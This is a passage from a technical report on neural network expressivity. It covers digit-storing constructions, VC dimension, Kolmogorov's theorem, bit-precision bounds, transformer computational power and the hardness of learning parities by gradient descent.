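| $m_2 = 1$ | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| $m_2 = 2$ | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| $m_2 = 3$ | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Then we pack the table into one integer $J$ by writing the codes in a row, 4456456656676678, and reading them as a number in base 17 (one more than the number of cells). In decimal, $J$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$.

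The activation function $\varrho$ outputs the right digit. For negative inputs it rounds down. For positive inputs it is constant between one whole number and the next, and its values are the digits of all the one-digit numbers in base 2 (0, 1), then the two-digit numbers in base 3 (00, 01, 02, 10, 11, 12, 20, 21, 22), then the three-digit numbers in base 4, and so on. The 16-digit numbers in base 17 come much later, and $J$ is one of them. If the digits of $J$ begin at position $N$, here about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$, then $\varrho(N + r)$ is the code for the cell with address $r$.

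On the input (0.5, 0.8), the network computes:

$$\varrho(3 \times 0.5 - 4) = \varrho(-2.5) = -3, \qquad \varrho(3 \times 0.8 - 4) = \varrho(-1.6) = -2$$

Adding 4 to each gives $m_1 = 1$ and $m_2 = 2$, so the address is $1 + 4 \times 2 = 9$. The neuron in the second layer has $N$ in its bias and outputs $\varrho(N + 9) = 6$. The output layer converts this code to the value $-1 + 6/4 = 0.5$, while the true average is 0.65.

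This grid is too coarse to be useful. In some cells the error comes close to 0.5, and a network that always outputs 0.5 would do just as well. A finer grid makes the error as small as we like with the same three neurons, but $N$ gets longer.

### How long the stored integer becomes

In the example, $N$ already has 68 binary digits, more than the 53 significant binary digits of a standard double-precision number. With $K$ cells, $N$ has about $K \log_2(K + 1)$ binary digits, provided there are at least as many cells as rounding levels.

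With ten inputs and the same four values per input, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ cells. The network has 11 hidden neurons, but $N$ has about 1,048,576 × 20, or 21 million, binary digits. This single weight takes up 2.6 megabytes, and the grid is still as coarse as before. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for the average of ten inputs, the construction needs 21 values per input. There would then be about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ cells, and the weight would take up about 92 terabytes.

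A second version by Cheng and colleagues stores the changes between neighbouring cells. This takes about 2.3 binary digits per cell and would reduce the 21 million to 2.4 million. They also tested the constructions in exact arithmetic on six functions of two or three inputs, using integers of up to roughly 10 million binary digits. All measured errors were within the stated bound.

The function $\varrho$ is as artificial as the list of polynomials, but Cheng and colleagues can replace it with a simple formula at the cost of two more neurons. The new activation function is $2^t - 1$ for negative $t$ and the floor of $t$ otherwise. It finds a digit by arithmetic instead of looking it up. To get the hundreds digit of 4,456, for example, we can calculate

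$$\lfloor 4456/100 \rfloor - 10 \times \lfloor 4456/1000 \rfloor = 44 - 40 = 4$$

The exponential part of the function computes the power to divide by, and the floor part rounds down. With ten inputs, this takes 13 neurons.

### Why one neuron fewer fails

The proof that $d$ neurons aren't enough covers almost any activation function, including $\varrho$. Suppose the first hidden layer has fewer than $d$ neurons. It computes fewer than $d$ weighted sums of the $d$ inputs, so we can move through the input cube in some direction without changing those sums. For example, a single neuron that receives $x_1 - x_2$ gives the same output at (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). If the target has different values at those two points, the network must be wrong at one of them, however precise its weights are.

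A network with $d$ neurons can avoid this problem only if they are all in one layer. But then each neuron's output is constant along some direction, so differentiating the network's output once along each of these directions gives zero. Differentiating $e^{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}$ along any $d$ directions never gives zero everywhere, and Cheng and colleagues deduce that every such network approximates this function with an error of at least some fixed amount.

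The exact minimum also depends on whether the activation function must be continuous and on how we measure error, which a casual statement would leave out. The function $\varrho$ has jumps, and for two inputs no continuous activation function can succeed with three neurons. A continuous one can succeed if we measure the average error over the cube instead of the worst error.

### One weight that can produce any labelling

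Claims about classification have the same weakness. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. When it is finite, a classifier's error on enough examples is a reliable estimate of its error on new data. The VC dimension sometimes equals the number of weights, as it does for straight lines that divide a plane in two, which have three weights and VC dimension 3.

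It fails for the classifier that outputs the sign of $\sin(ax)$. This has a single weight $a$, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, its VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of signs on well-chosen points. The points 2, 4 and 8 show how. There are eight ways to label them, and eight values of $a$ produce them all:

| $a$ | Sign at $x = 2$ | Sign at $x = 4$ | Sign at $x = 8$ |
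|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi/16$ | + | + | + |
| $3\pi/16$ | + | + | − |
| $5\pi/16$ | + | − | + |
| $7\pi/16$ | + | − | − |
| $9\pi/16$ | − | + | + |
| $11\pi/16$ | − | + | − |
| $13\pi/16$ | − | − | + |
| $15\pi/16$ | − | − | − |

We can find $a$ by writing the labels as binary digits after the point, with 0 for plus and 1 for minus, and adding a final 1. The labels −, +, − give 0.1011 in binary, which is 11/16, so $a = 11\pi/16$. Doubling $x$ moves the binary digits of $ax/\pi$ one place to the left, and $\sin(ax)$ is negative exactly when the whole-number part of $ax/\pi$ is odd, that is, when the digit just before the point is 1. The same method works for any number of points in the sequence 2, 4, 8, 16, and so on.

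Infinite VC dimension requires only that, for each size, some set of that many points can be labeled in every way. The sine classifier can't label every set in every way. For example, it can't give the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the signs +, +, −, +. The first two signs force $a$ to lie between 0 and $\pi/2$ (up to full turns), the third narrows this to between $\pi/3$ and $\pi/2$, and $\sin(4a)$ is then negative. Cheng and colleagues show that the network with $d + 1$ neurons can label any finite set of distinct points in any way.

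Limiting the size of the weights doesn't prevent this, since $a$ never exceeds $\pi$ in the table. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a similar example with a square wave, which alternates between 0 and 1. A fixed square wave has VC dimension 0, since it can label any set of points in only one way. But if its input is a weighted sum whose weight vector has length 1 and can point in any direction, the VC dimension is infinite. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) uses repeated doubling to store a dataset in the digits of one parameter. The paper offers this partly as entertainment, but also as a warning against judging a model's complexity by counting its parameters.

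### The dispute over Kolmogorov's theorem

Researchers argued about fixed-size networks well before Maiorov and Pinkus. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of $n$ inputs between 0 and 1 can take the form

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} g_q\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n} h_{pq}(x_p)\right)$$

Each function on the right is continuous and takes one variable. The inner functions $h_{pq}$ are the same for every $f$, while the outer functions $g_q$ depend on $f$. The formula represents $f$ exactly, and it looks like a network with two hidden layers and a fixed number of neurons. In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen suggested that it could help explain multilayer networks.

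Girosi and Poggio replied in *Representation Properties of Networks* (1989), subtitled "Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant". Their longer memo from the same year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, gives two reasons. A network that learns from examples must be smooth to generalize and withstand noise, but Kolmogorov's inner functions are extremely irregular. A useful network also has fixed neurons and adjustable weights, whereas Kolmogorov's formula needs new outer functions for every target. Describing an outer function takes at least as many bits as describing the target itself, so having few neurons doesn't make the description shorter.

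The memo also draws on the mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin, who showed that some smooth functions of several variables can't be built from equally smooth functions of fewer variables. Poggio and Girosi conclude that the number of variables is a poor measure of a function's complexity, and the same is true of the number of neurons. Their objection to the irregularity needs qualifying, because *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) cites an algorithm for computing inner functions that are Lipschitz, meaning their steepness is limited. Such functions can still have sharp corners in every interval, however small.

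Kurkova (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, answered that networks only have to approximate functions. Kolmogorov's irregular functions are limits of staircase functions, which ordinary sigmoid neurons can approximate as closely as we like. In her version, the inner functions send small boxes of the input cube to separate intervals on a line, and the outer function gives each interval the value of $f$ on its box. The network with $d + 1$ neurons uses the same scheme of addresses and stored values.

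Kurkova's argument also explains the number $2n + 1$. The boxes have gaps between them, so she uses $2n + 1$ shifted copies of the grid. Each of a point's $n$ coordinates can fall into a gap in at most one copy, so the point lies inside a box in at least $n + 1$ copies, which is a majority.

But smaller boxes need more steps, and therefore more neurons. Kurkova made the theorem relevant to ordinary networks by giving up its most surprising feature, the fixed size. Both sides were right because they were making different claims. Kolmogorov's formula doesn't show that a fixed number of ordinary neurons can represent everything, but its proof does contain a usable method of approximation.

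The theorem returned to prominence in 2024, when Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), named after Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold. A KAN learns the one-variable functions themselves, typically as smooth curves with adjustable shapes. *GKAN* (2024), which applies KANs to graphs, recalls the 1989 objection and notes that Liu and colleagues were more optimistic. They allowed more layers than Kolmogorov's formula has, and assumed that most functions of practical interest are smooth and have a simple compositional structure.

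That assumption may be reasonable, but it replaces the theorem instead of following from it. *SW-KAN* (2026) still describes the theorem as the theoretical foundation of KANs and stresses that the representation is exact. But sums and compositions of differentiable functions are differentiable, so a KAN built from differentiable curves can't exactly represent even $|x_1 - x_2|$, which the two-neuron ReLU network computes. It can approximate this function, but Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't guarantee how well a KAN of a given size will do so.

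### Restricting the activation function

Yarotsky also proves a restricted version of the naive claim, that no finite collection of activation functions is superexpressive if each function consists of finitely many Pfaffian pieces. Roughly, a piece is Pfaffian if we can build it from functions whose derivatives are polynomials in the input and in the functions themselves. Most common activation functions, including ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, meet this condition.

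The proof works by counting how often a network's output can change sign. With one input and one hidden layer of $k$ ReLU neurons, the output is a line with at most $k$ bends, so it has at most $k + 1$ straight pieces and at most $k + 1$ sign changes, whatever the weights. The function $\sin(1000\pi x)$ changes sign 999 times between 0 and 1, so approximating it with an error below 1 takes at least 998 neurons. Deeper networks can change sign more often, but any fixed architecture with these activation functions still has a limit, and some target function changes sign more often than that limit allows.

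The repaired claim is weaker than the original. Only some targets must need more neurons, since a constant function never does, and the claim doesn't specify how fast the number must grow. The restriction may also exclude too much. It rules out sine, which isn't Pfaffian on the whole number line because it oscillates forever, but Yarotsky leaves open whether sine on its own is superexpressive. Some theorems about convergence also have to exclude this kind of oscillation. Another way to repair the claim is to allow any activation function and limit the number of binary digits in the weights.

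## Limiting the weights: precision, continuity and learnability

Banning unusual activation functions doesn't stop a designer from storing a table in the digits of a weight. No ReLU network of fixed size can approximate every function, but a very deep one can extract those digits, so it needs far fewer weights than an ordinary network to reach a given accuracy.

To read binary digits, a network needs a step that outputs 0 for numbers below 1 and 1 for numbers above it. Two ReLU neurons come close:

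$$\mathrm{step}(z) = \tfrac{1}{\delta}\max(0,\ z-1) - \tfrac{1}{\delta}\max(0,\ z-1-\delta)$$

The step is 0 up to $z = 1$, rises along a steep ramp, and is 1 from $z = 1 + \delta$. Suppose a weight is 0.71875, or 0.10111 in binary. The network doubles it to 1.4375, and the step gives the first digit, 1. The network subtracts that digit and doubles again to get 0.875, so the second digit is 0. The next two rounds give 1.75 and 1.5, so the third and fourth digits are both 1. The last binary digit is there only to keep these values clear of the ramp. Each digit needs more layers, so reading a long number needs a deep network.

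Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019, *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*) use this to approximate every function of $d$ inputs with smoothness $s$. Roughly, $s$ is the number of derivatives that stay within a fixed limit, and $s = 1$ means the function's steepness is limited. They cut the input cube into coarse patches and each coarse patch into fine ones. One weight per coarse patch describes the target function on all the fine patches inside it. The function takes similar values on neighbouring fine patches, so each fine patch adds only a few digits to the weight. Given an input, the network picks the weight for the coarse patch that contains it and reads the weight's digits until it reaches the input's fine patch.

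For an error of $\varepsilon$, this takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/2s}$ weights of about $\varepsilon^{-d/2s}$ bits each. An ordinary ReLU network needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ weights, but only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits for each. If the network uses a periodic activation function as well as ReLU, a single weight can hold all the information. The table gives these figures for ten inputs, $s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constant factors.

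| Network | Weights that store the target | Bits in each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | $10^{10}$ | 3 | $3 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Very deep ReLU | $10^5$ | $10^5$ | $10^{10}$ |
| ReLU and a periodic function | 1 | $3 \times 10^{10}$ | $3 \times 10^{10}$ |

The very deep network has 100,000 times fewer weights but takes up about the same total storage, because each weight takes up 12.5 kilobytes. A standard single-precision number takes up 4 bytes.

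ReLU networks can't reduce the number of weights any further. Packing the digits into fewer weights makes each number longer, so the network needs more layers to extract the digits, and those layers add weights. At $10^5$ weights of $10^5$ bits each, the part of the network that extracts the digits is already about as large as the part that stores them. A periodic function avoids this problem because it can reach the right digit by repeated halving.

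Requiring ordinary fully connected layers doesn't prevent digit storage either. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk prove almost the same result for such layers with width $2d + 10$, or 30 neurons for ten inputs. Limiting the depth does prevent it for ReLU networks, because the best rate requires a depth almost proportional to the number of weights, as Yarotsky proved in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018). But the network with a periodic function needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers, so a general fix has to restrict the weights themselves.

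### Counting bits

Cheng and colleagues define the bit complexity of a network with rational weights as the total number of bits in its nonzero weights, each written as a fraction in lowest terms. A weight takes one bit for its sign plus the binary digits of its numerator and denominator. The weight 1 is 1/1 and takes three bits, while 0.5 is 1/2 and takes four. The six-weight network from the start of this report therefore has a bit complexity of 19.

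If the architecture is fixed, weights with $B$ bits in total can produce at most $2^B$ different functions. Approximating every target in a class to within $\varepsilon$ takes some minimum number of functions, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the metric entropy of the class. No method can reach this accuracy for every target with fewer bits. For functions of $d$ variables with smoothness $s$, the metric entropy grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

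A short argument by Vozmishchev (2026), in *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, shows where the limit comes from. Take functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with steepness at most 1, and allow an error of 0.01. On this interval, 24 triangular bumps, each 1/48 high, fit side by side. Including or omitting each bump gives $2^{24}$ functions. Any two of them differ by 1/48 (about 0.021) somewhere, which is more than twice the allowed error, so each function needs its own approximation. Fewer than 24 bits can't distinguish that many approximations. The argument only counts strings of bits, so it applies equally to networks, formulas and computer programs.

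With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, two bumps fit along each axis, which makes 1,024 in total. The argument therefore guarantees only that at least 1,024 bits are needed, far below the $10^{10}$ in the table. The table shows how the number of bits grows, but its entries aren't estimates of file sizes.

The claim that greater accuracy needs a larger network becomes true for these classes of targets if size is measured in bits. It then holds with any activation function, even for the network with $d + 1$ neurons. But the claim is no longer specific to networks, and it doesn't exclude digit storage, since the very deep ReLU network uses about as few bits in total as the metric entropy allows.

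To exclude digit storage, we have to limit the bits in each weight. In *Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Encodable Weights in Smoothness Spaces*, Gühring and Raslan (2020) call weights encodable if each takes at most a constant times $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The number of weights must then be at least the metric entropy divided by the bits per weight. This again gives the ordinary count of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

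A designer could still store the table in the pattern of connections by letting that pattern depend on the target. Gühring and Raslan account for this by also counting the bits that describe the connections. A network with $M$ nonzero weights needs only about $\log_2 M$ extra bits per weight, so the lower bound still holds with a slightly larger logarithmic factor. They also build constant-depth networks with encodable weights that nearly reach the bound, so the restriction limits ordinary constructions very little.

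The same counting argument limits memorization. Wei, Chen and Ma (2023), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, discuss a published network that memorizes $n$ arbitrary labels with far fewer than $n$ weights, and point out that this is impossible with finite precision. For example, a million yes-or-no labels can be assigned in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways, so a network with fixed wiring and 16-bit weights needs at least 62,500 weights to memorize whichever assignment it is given.

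### Whether networks beat the curse of dimensionality

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the number of weights as the number of inputs increases. Several theorems seem to show that neural networks avoid it. In *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Mao and Xu (2026) re-examine these theorems by counting bits.

Some of the theorems concern networks with one hidden layer and targets in a Barron space, which consists roughly of weighted averages of single neurons. With $N$ weights, the error falls at least as fast as $N^{-1/2}$, however many inputs there are. Mao and Xu attribute this to the targets, which form an unusually small class of functions. With ten inputs and ReLU, the metric entropy of the Barron space grows as slowly as that of functions with smoothness 6.5. The network's error on the Barron space falls like $N^{-0.65}$, as does the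 error of polynomials on those smooth functions.

The very deep ReLU networks, by contrast, approximate ordinary smooth targets. With $N$ weights their error is $N^{-2s/d}$, where polynomials achieve only $N^{-s/d}$. Mao and Xu find that this advantage disappears when size is measured in bits. A small change in an early weight can grow at every later layer, so they allow about $N^2$ bits for each weight. With $N_b$ bits in total, they guarantee an error of order $N_b^{-2s/3d}$, which is worse than the polynomials' $N_b^{-s/d}$ (up to a logarithmic factor).

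However, they note that their bound may not be sharp, and Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk's estimate suggests that it isn't. With about $N$ bits per weight instead of $N^2$, the total is about $N^2$ bits and the error is of order $N_b^{-s/d}$, which matches the metric entropy. By this measure, very deep networks are therefore probably no worse than polynomials. They can't be fundamentally better, because no method can do better than the metric entropy allows.

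### Requiring the weights to depend continuously on the target

Another repair leaves precision unlimited and restricts how the designer chooses the weights. The map from targets to weights must be continuous, so that a small change in the target changes the weights only slightly. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, proved that under this condition the worst error with $n$ weights is at least of order $n^{-s/d}$. With ten inputs and $s = 1$, an error of 0.1 then requires on the order of $10^{10}$ weights, and storing information in the weights' digits can't reduce this number.

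The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one weight. Choose two functions $g_1$ and $g_2$, and consider all the targets

$$f = \cos\theta\, g_1 + \sin\theta\, g_2$$

As $\theta$ increases, these targets trace a circle, with $f$ and $-f$ at opposite points. Let $a(f)$ be the weight chosen for $f$. Moving halfway round the circle swaps $f$ and $-f$, so the difference $a(f) - a(-f)$ changes sign. The difference varies continuously, so it is zero somewhere on the way. There the network has the same weight for $f$ and $-f$, so it computes the same function for both, and its error on at least one of them is at least the largest value of $|f|$.

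With $n$ weights, the circle becomes a sphere of combinations of $n + 1$ functions, and Borsuk's theorem on opposite points replaces the argument about signs. *Optimal Approximation of Elliptic Problems by Linear and Nonlinear Mappings I* gives a general version of this proof. For smooth targets, the functions can be $n + 1$ bumps in separate cells of the input cube. Each bump is about $n^{-1/d}$ wide and can be about $n^{-s/d}$ high without exceeding the limits on its derivatives, which gives the bound. The proof doesn't depend on how the network turns weights into a function, so the bound holds for every activation function.

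Digit storage breaks the continuity condition badly. In the three-neuron example from the previous section, the network stored the average of two inputs in an integer of about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$. The first digit recorded the target's value at the corner (0, 0), which is 0, rounded down to a multiple of a quarter. If the target were a billionth lower at that corner, the digit would drop from 4 to 3, and the stored integer would fall by about $4.6 \times 10^{19}$.

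Requiring the network's function to depend continuously on its weights isn't enough. *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (Cohen, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) points out that a one-parameter curve can pass as close as we like to every function in the class, much as a long enough thread can pass near every point in a room. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains that a small change in the parameter then usually changes the function a great deal, so nobody could find the right value in practice.

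### From continuity to stability

A continuous map can still be so sensitive that rounding errors ruin the result. Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the weights change by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the target, and that the function change by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the weights. These limits allow for noise in the data and rounding in the computer.

If we require stability and measure error by the average squared difference, counting weights gives the same convergence rates as counting bits. Cohen and colleagues prove that $26n$ weights with $\gamma = 2$ are enough to bring the error within three times the best that any method could achieve with $n$ bits. Conversely, if the error of a stable method falls like a power of the number of weights, the best possible error with the same number of bits falls at least as fast.

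Theorists have also tried weaker and stronger forms of the condition. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) compares the condition with Lipschitz widths, which limit only how much the function can change when the weights change.

The continuity assumption seems to fit ordinary training fairly well. If we fix the starting weights, the order of the examples and the number of steps, and use a smooth activation function, each step of gradient descent depends continuously on the training labels. The final weights therefore do too, and the 1989 bound applies. ReLU is a borderline case because its derivative jumps at zero. Stability is less certain, because small differences can grow over many thousands of steps and no fixed $\gamma$ is guaranteed to hold.

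The condition doesn't make good weights easy to find. *Nonlinear manifold approximation using compositional polynomial networks* (2025) notes that even for stable methods, choosing the best parameters may require solving an NP-hard problem, for which no efficient algorithm is known. The bound also concerns the worst target in a large class. Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, and in the worst case they would need impractically many weights, so their targets must have more structure than smoothness alone.

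### Requiring that a sample of data be enough

Anyone who trains a network has examples of the target, not a full description of it. Wei and colleagues build this into their definition of approximation. Ordinarily, a family of networks approximates a family of targets if for every target there is a network with small error. They call an approximation statistically meaningful, with error $\varepsilon$ and $n$ samples, if there is a training loss such that the following holds for every target:

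1. Draw $n$ random inputs and label them with the target's values.
2. Choose the network in the family with the lowest average training loss on these examples.
3. With probability at least 0.99, its expected error on new inputs is at most $\varepsilon$.

The training loss may depend on the weights, so it can favour some networks over others that fit equally well. But the loss has to be the same for every target, so a designer can't build the answer into it.

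The definition rules out, for example, the classifier that outputs the sign of $\sin(ax)$. With a suitable choice of $a$, it can label a long list of the points 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on in any way. If the inputs come from this list and we see only a few labels, every labelling of the remaining points is still a possible target, so no training loss can determine which one is right. The family approximates all these targets perfectly in the ordinary sense, but the approximation isn't statistically meaningful.

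To prove that an approximation is meaningful, Wei and colleagues use the smallest change to the weights that would make the network misclassify a given input. They call this the all-layer margin. If a network with $p$ weights has a margin of at least $\gamma$ on nearly all inputs, and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most $\alpha$, then the number of samples needed is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{\alpha^2 \log p}{\gamma^2} + 1\right)$$

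Going from a million weights to a trillion only doubles $\log p$, so large networks aren't a problem. But halving the margin multiplies the main term by four. A network that reads the 100,000th binary digit of a weight can go wrong if that weight changes by $2^{-100{,}000}$, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for such a network.

Wei and colleagues apply the definition to Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. They construct transformers that imitate any machine that runs for at most $T$ steps. The number of samples needed is polynomial in $\log T$, the number of symbols and the number of internal states, whereas the known bounds for earlier constructions grow at least in proportion to $T$. The new construction also needs only about $\log\log T$ bits of precision instead of at least $\log T$. For a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is about 20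 and $\log_2\log_2 T$ is about 4.3.

The definition assumes that we can find the network with the lowest training loss. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing their margin-based loss is computationally intractable. Their theorem therefore shows that the data contain enough information to identify a good network, but not that gradient descent would find it. Whether gradient descent would find it also depends on how precisely training computes the gradients.

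### Precision and the power of recurrent networks

Theorems about what networks can compute are especially sensitive to precision. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates the values of a fixed set of neurons. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine. Wei and colleagues note that the proof needs unlimited precision in the neurons' values.

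One neuron can store the tape to the left of the machine's current position as a string of digits, and another can store the tape to the right. Halving a value makes room for a new first digit, and doubling it brings the next digit to the front, as in the deep ReLU network. The values the neurons compute contain the digits, so limiting only the precision of the weights wouldn't exclude this construction.

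Suppose instead that the network has ten neurons with 32 bits each, so it can be in at most $2^{320}$ different states. It must read two strings of 321 bits, one after the other, and decide whether they are equal. There are $2^{321}$ possible first strings, so at least two of them leave the network in the same state. If the second string matches one of these two, the network gives the same answer for both, and is wrong for one. This holds for any weights and any activation function, so with limited precision the network can no longer simulate every Turing machine, or even reliably compare two 321-bit strings.

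A laptop, which we call a general-purpose computer, also has finitely many states, but we can add memory to it without changing its processor. The recurrent network's only memory is the digits of its neurons. Wei and colleagues mention another construction in which a recurrent network with finite precision can simulate any Turing machine, because it has a separate memory that grows as it runs. A claim of this kind should therefore specify which part of the system can grow.

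### Precision and the power of transformers

A transformer reads all $n$ input symbols at once. For each position, its attention layers compute a weighted average of information from other positions. It can also write output symbols one at a time and read them back, which gives it a growing memory. In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, again assuming unlimited precision.

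Recent papers use several definitions of fixed precision. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), every weight and intermediate value must belong to one finite set of numbers, and the transformer rounds the result of each operation to that set. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) keeps $q$ decimal places and replaces anything larger than $10^q$ with infinity. It proves that transformers with this restriction are not Turing complete.

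Limited precision can prevent a transformer from averaging over long inputs. To average over $n$ positions equally, a transformer gives each a weight of $1/n$. If it keeps only three decimal places, this weight becomes 0 once $n$ exceeds 1,000. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with a constant number of bits of precision can compute only functions in the class AC⁰, even if they write a number of intermediate symbols proportional to $\log n$. AC⁰ contains the functions that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. A classical theorem shows that parity is not in AC⁰, so no choice of weights lets such a transformer compute parity at every input length.

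Many theorists instead let the precision grow like $\log n$, which is enough to represent $1/n$. A transformer can then average its input bits to decide whether more than half of them are 1, a function that isn't in AC⁰ either. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that any function that such a transformer computes in a single step can also be computed by a fixed-depth circuit with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

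| Network | Precision of its values | Steps before the answer | What it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, fixed width | Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Recurrent, fixed width | Fixed | Unlimited | Only what a fixed number of states allows |
| Transformer | Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |
| Transformer | About $\log n$ bits | One | At most what fixed-depth threshold circuits can |
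| Transformer | Fixed | At most about $\log n$ | At most AC⁰ |

Precision alone accounts for the difference between the two recurrent networks. The transformer results also allow different numbers of steps, so comparing the third row with the others would exaggerate the effect of precision. The averaging example is a fairer comparison because it needs only one step in either case.

Other assumptions narrow the fixed-precision class further. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) requires a single set of weights for inputs of every length. It cites a 2025 result by Li and Cotterell that such transformers, if they have no information about positions, recognize exactly the properties expressible in a simple logic. This logic can relate positions only through statements that something was true at some earlier point. It can express "a 1 came earlier" but not "the number of 1s is even".

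The exact precision needed is known for one task, deciding whether two strings of $m$ bits are equal. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) shows that, for a particular way of presenting the input, a transformer with one layer and one attention head that passes on a single number needs $m/2$ bits of precision, rounded up, and that this many are enough. With 32 bits of precision, it can compare strings of 64 bits but not 65.

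Engineers often mix numerical precisions within one network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) allows for this by letting a component such as attention use more bits internally than the transformer uses to pass values between components, as long as the two bit counts stay in proportion. It treats constant and growing precision as separate cases.

Whether $\log n$ bits or fixed precision better describes a real model depends on the length of its inputs. Distinguishing two averages over a million symbols that differ in a single symbol takes about 20 bits. A 32-bit number has enough significant digits for this, so assuming $\log n$ bits is reasonable at that length. A 16-bit number can take only 65,536 values, so fixed precision better describes a model that does all its arithmetic in 16 bits.

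## Claims about what gradient descent can learn

A network may be able to represent a function that training never finds. Parity is the usual example. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give weights with which one hidden layer of 101 ReLU neurons computes the parity of 100 bits exactly. But Abbe and Sandon trained a network to classify images of 169 randomly coloured squares by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. The network had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons and ordinary random starting weights, and they trained it by SGD on 1,000 images. It learned the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Results like this suggest the general claim that neural networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn parities.

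### Why the claim looks true

We can write each bit as −1 if it is set and +1 if it is not. The parity of a set of bits is then their product, which is +1 when an even number of them are set. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For example, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ agree when their product $x_1x_3$ is +1, which is true for half of all inputs.

This leaves gradient descent with very little to work from. With squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight $w$ is the average over inputs of

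$$2\,\big(N(x) - f(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial N(x)}{\partial w}$$

where $N$ is the network and $f$ the target. The target affects this average only through its correlation with $\partial N/\partial w$, which is the same function whatever the target is. One function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated ones, because its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own average square. If that average square is 1 and the target is one of $M$ parities, the squared correlation is at most $1/M$ on average.

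Abbe and Sandon measure this with cross-predictability. Draw two targets $F$ and $F'$ independently from the family, average their product over the inputs, square the result, and average over all such draws:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[F(x)F'(x)]\big)^2\Big]$$

For parities of $k$ bits out of $n$, the inner average is 1 if both draws give the same set of bits and 0 otherwise. Cross-predictability is then just the chance of drawing the same set twice, $1/\binom{n}{k}$. With 100 bits, this gives:

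| Bits in the parity | Possible parities | Cross-predictability | Typical correlation | Examples needed to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0025 | About 160,000 |
| 50 | $10^{29}$ | $10^{-29}$ | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ | About $10^{29}$ |

The last column uses the rule that detecting a correlation of $c$ takes about $1/c^2$ examples. Learning a parity of three bits is feasible given some time, but learning a parity of 50 bits seems hopeless.

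### Training that runs another algorithm

The examples themselves contain plenty of information. Suppose there are three bits, and the learner sees that 110 has odd parity, 011 even and 111 odd. Write $s_i = 1$ if bit $i$ belongs to the unknown set and 0 if not. Each example is then an equation in arithmetic modulo 2:

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 0, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 1$$

The first and third equations give $s_3 = 0$, the second then gives $s_2 = 0$, and so $s_1 = 1$. This method of solving such a system is called Gaussian elimination. It is fast, and for 100 bits it needs little more than 100 examples.

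Abbe and Sandon built a network that carries out Gaussian elimination while SGD trains it on one example at a time, even though SGD only adjusts the weights a little after each example and then discards the example. The network has one part for computation and another for memory.

The computing part is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, with one neuron for each gate. Each neuron outputs 2 for "true" and −2 for "false". An AND neuron adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true and −2 or −6 otherwise. The activation function turns everything above 1.5 into 2 and everything below −1.5 into −2. Its derivative is zero in both regions because it is flat there, so SGD never changes the circuit's weights.

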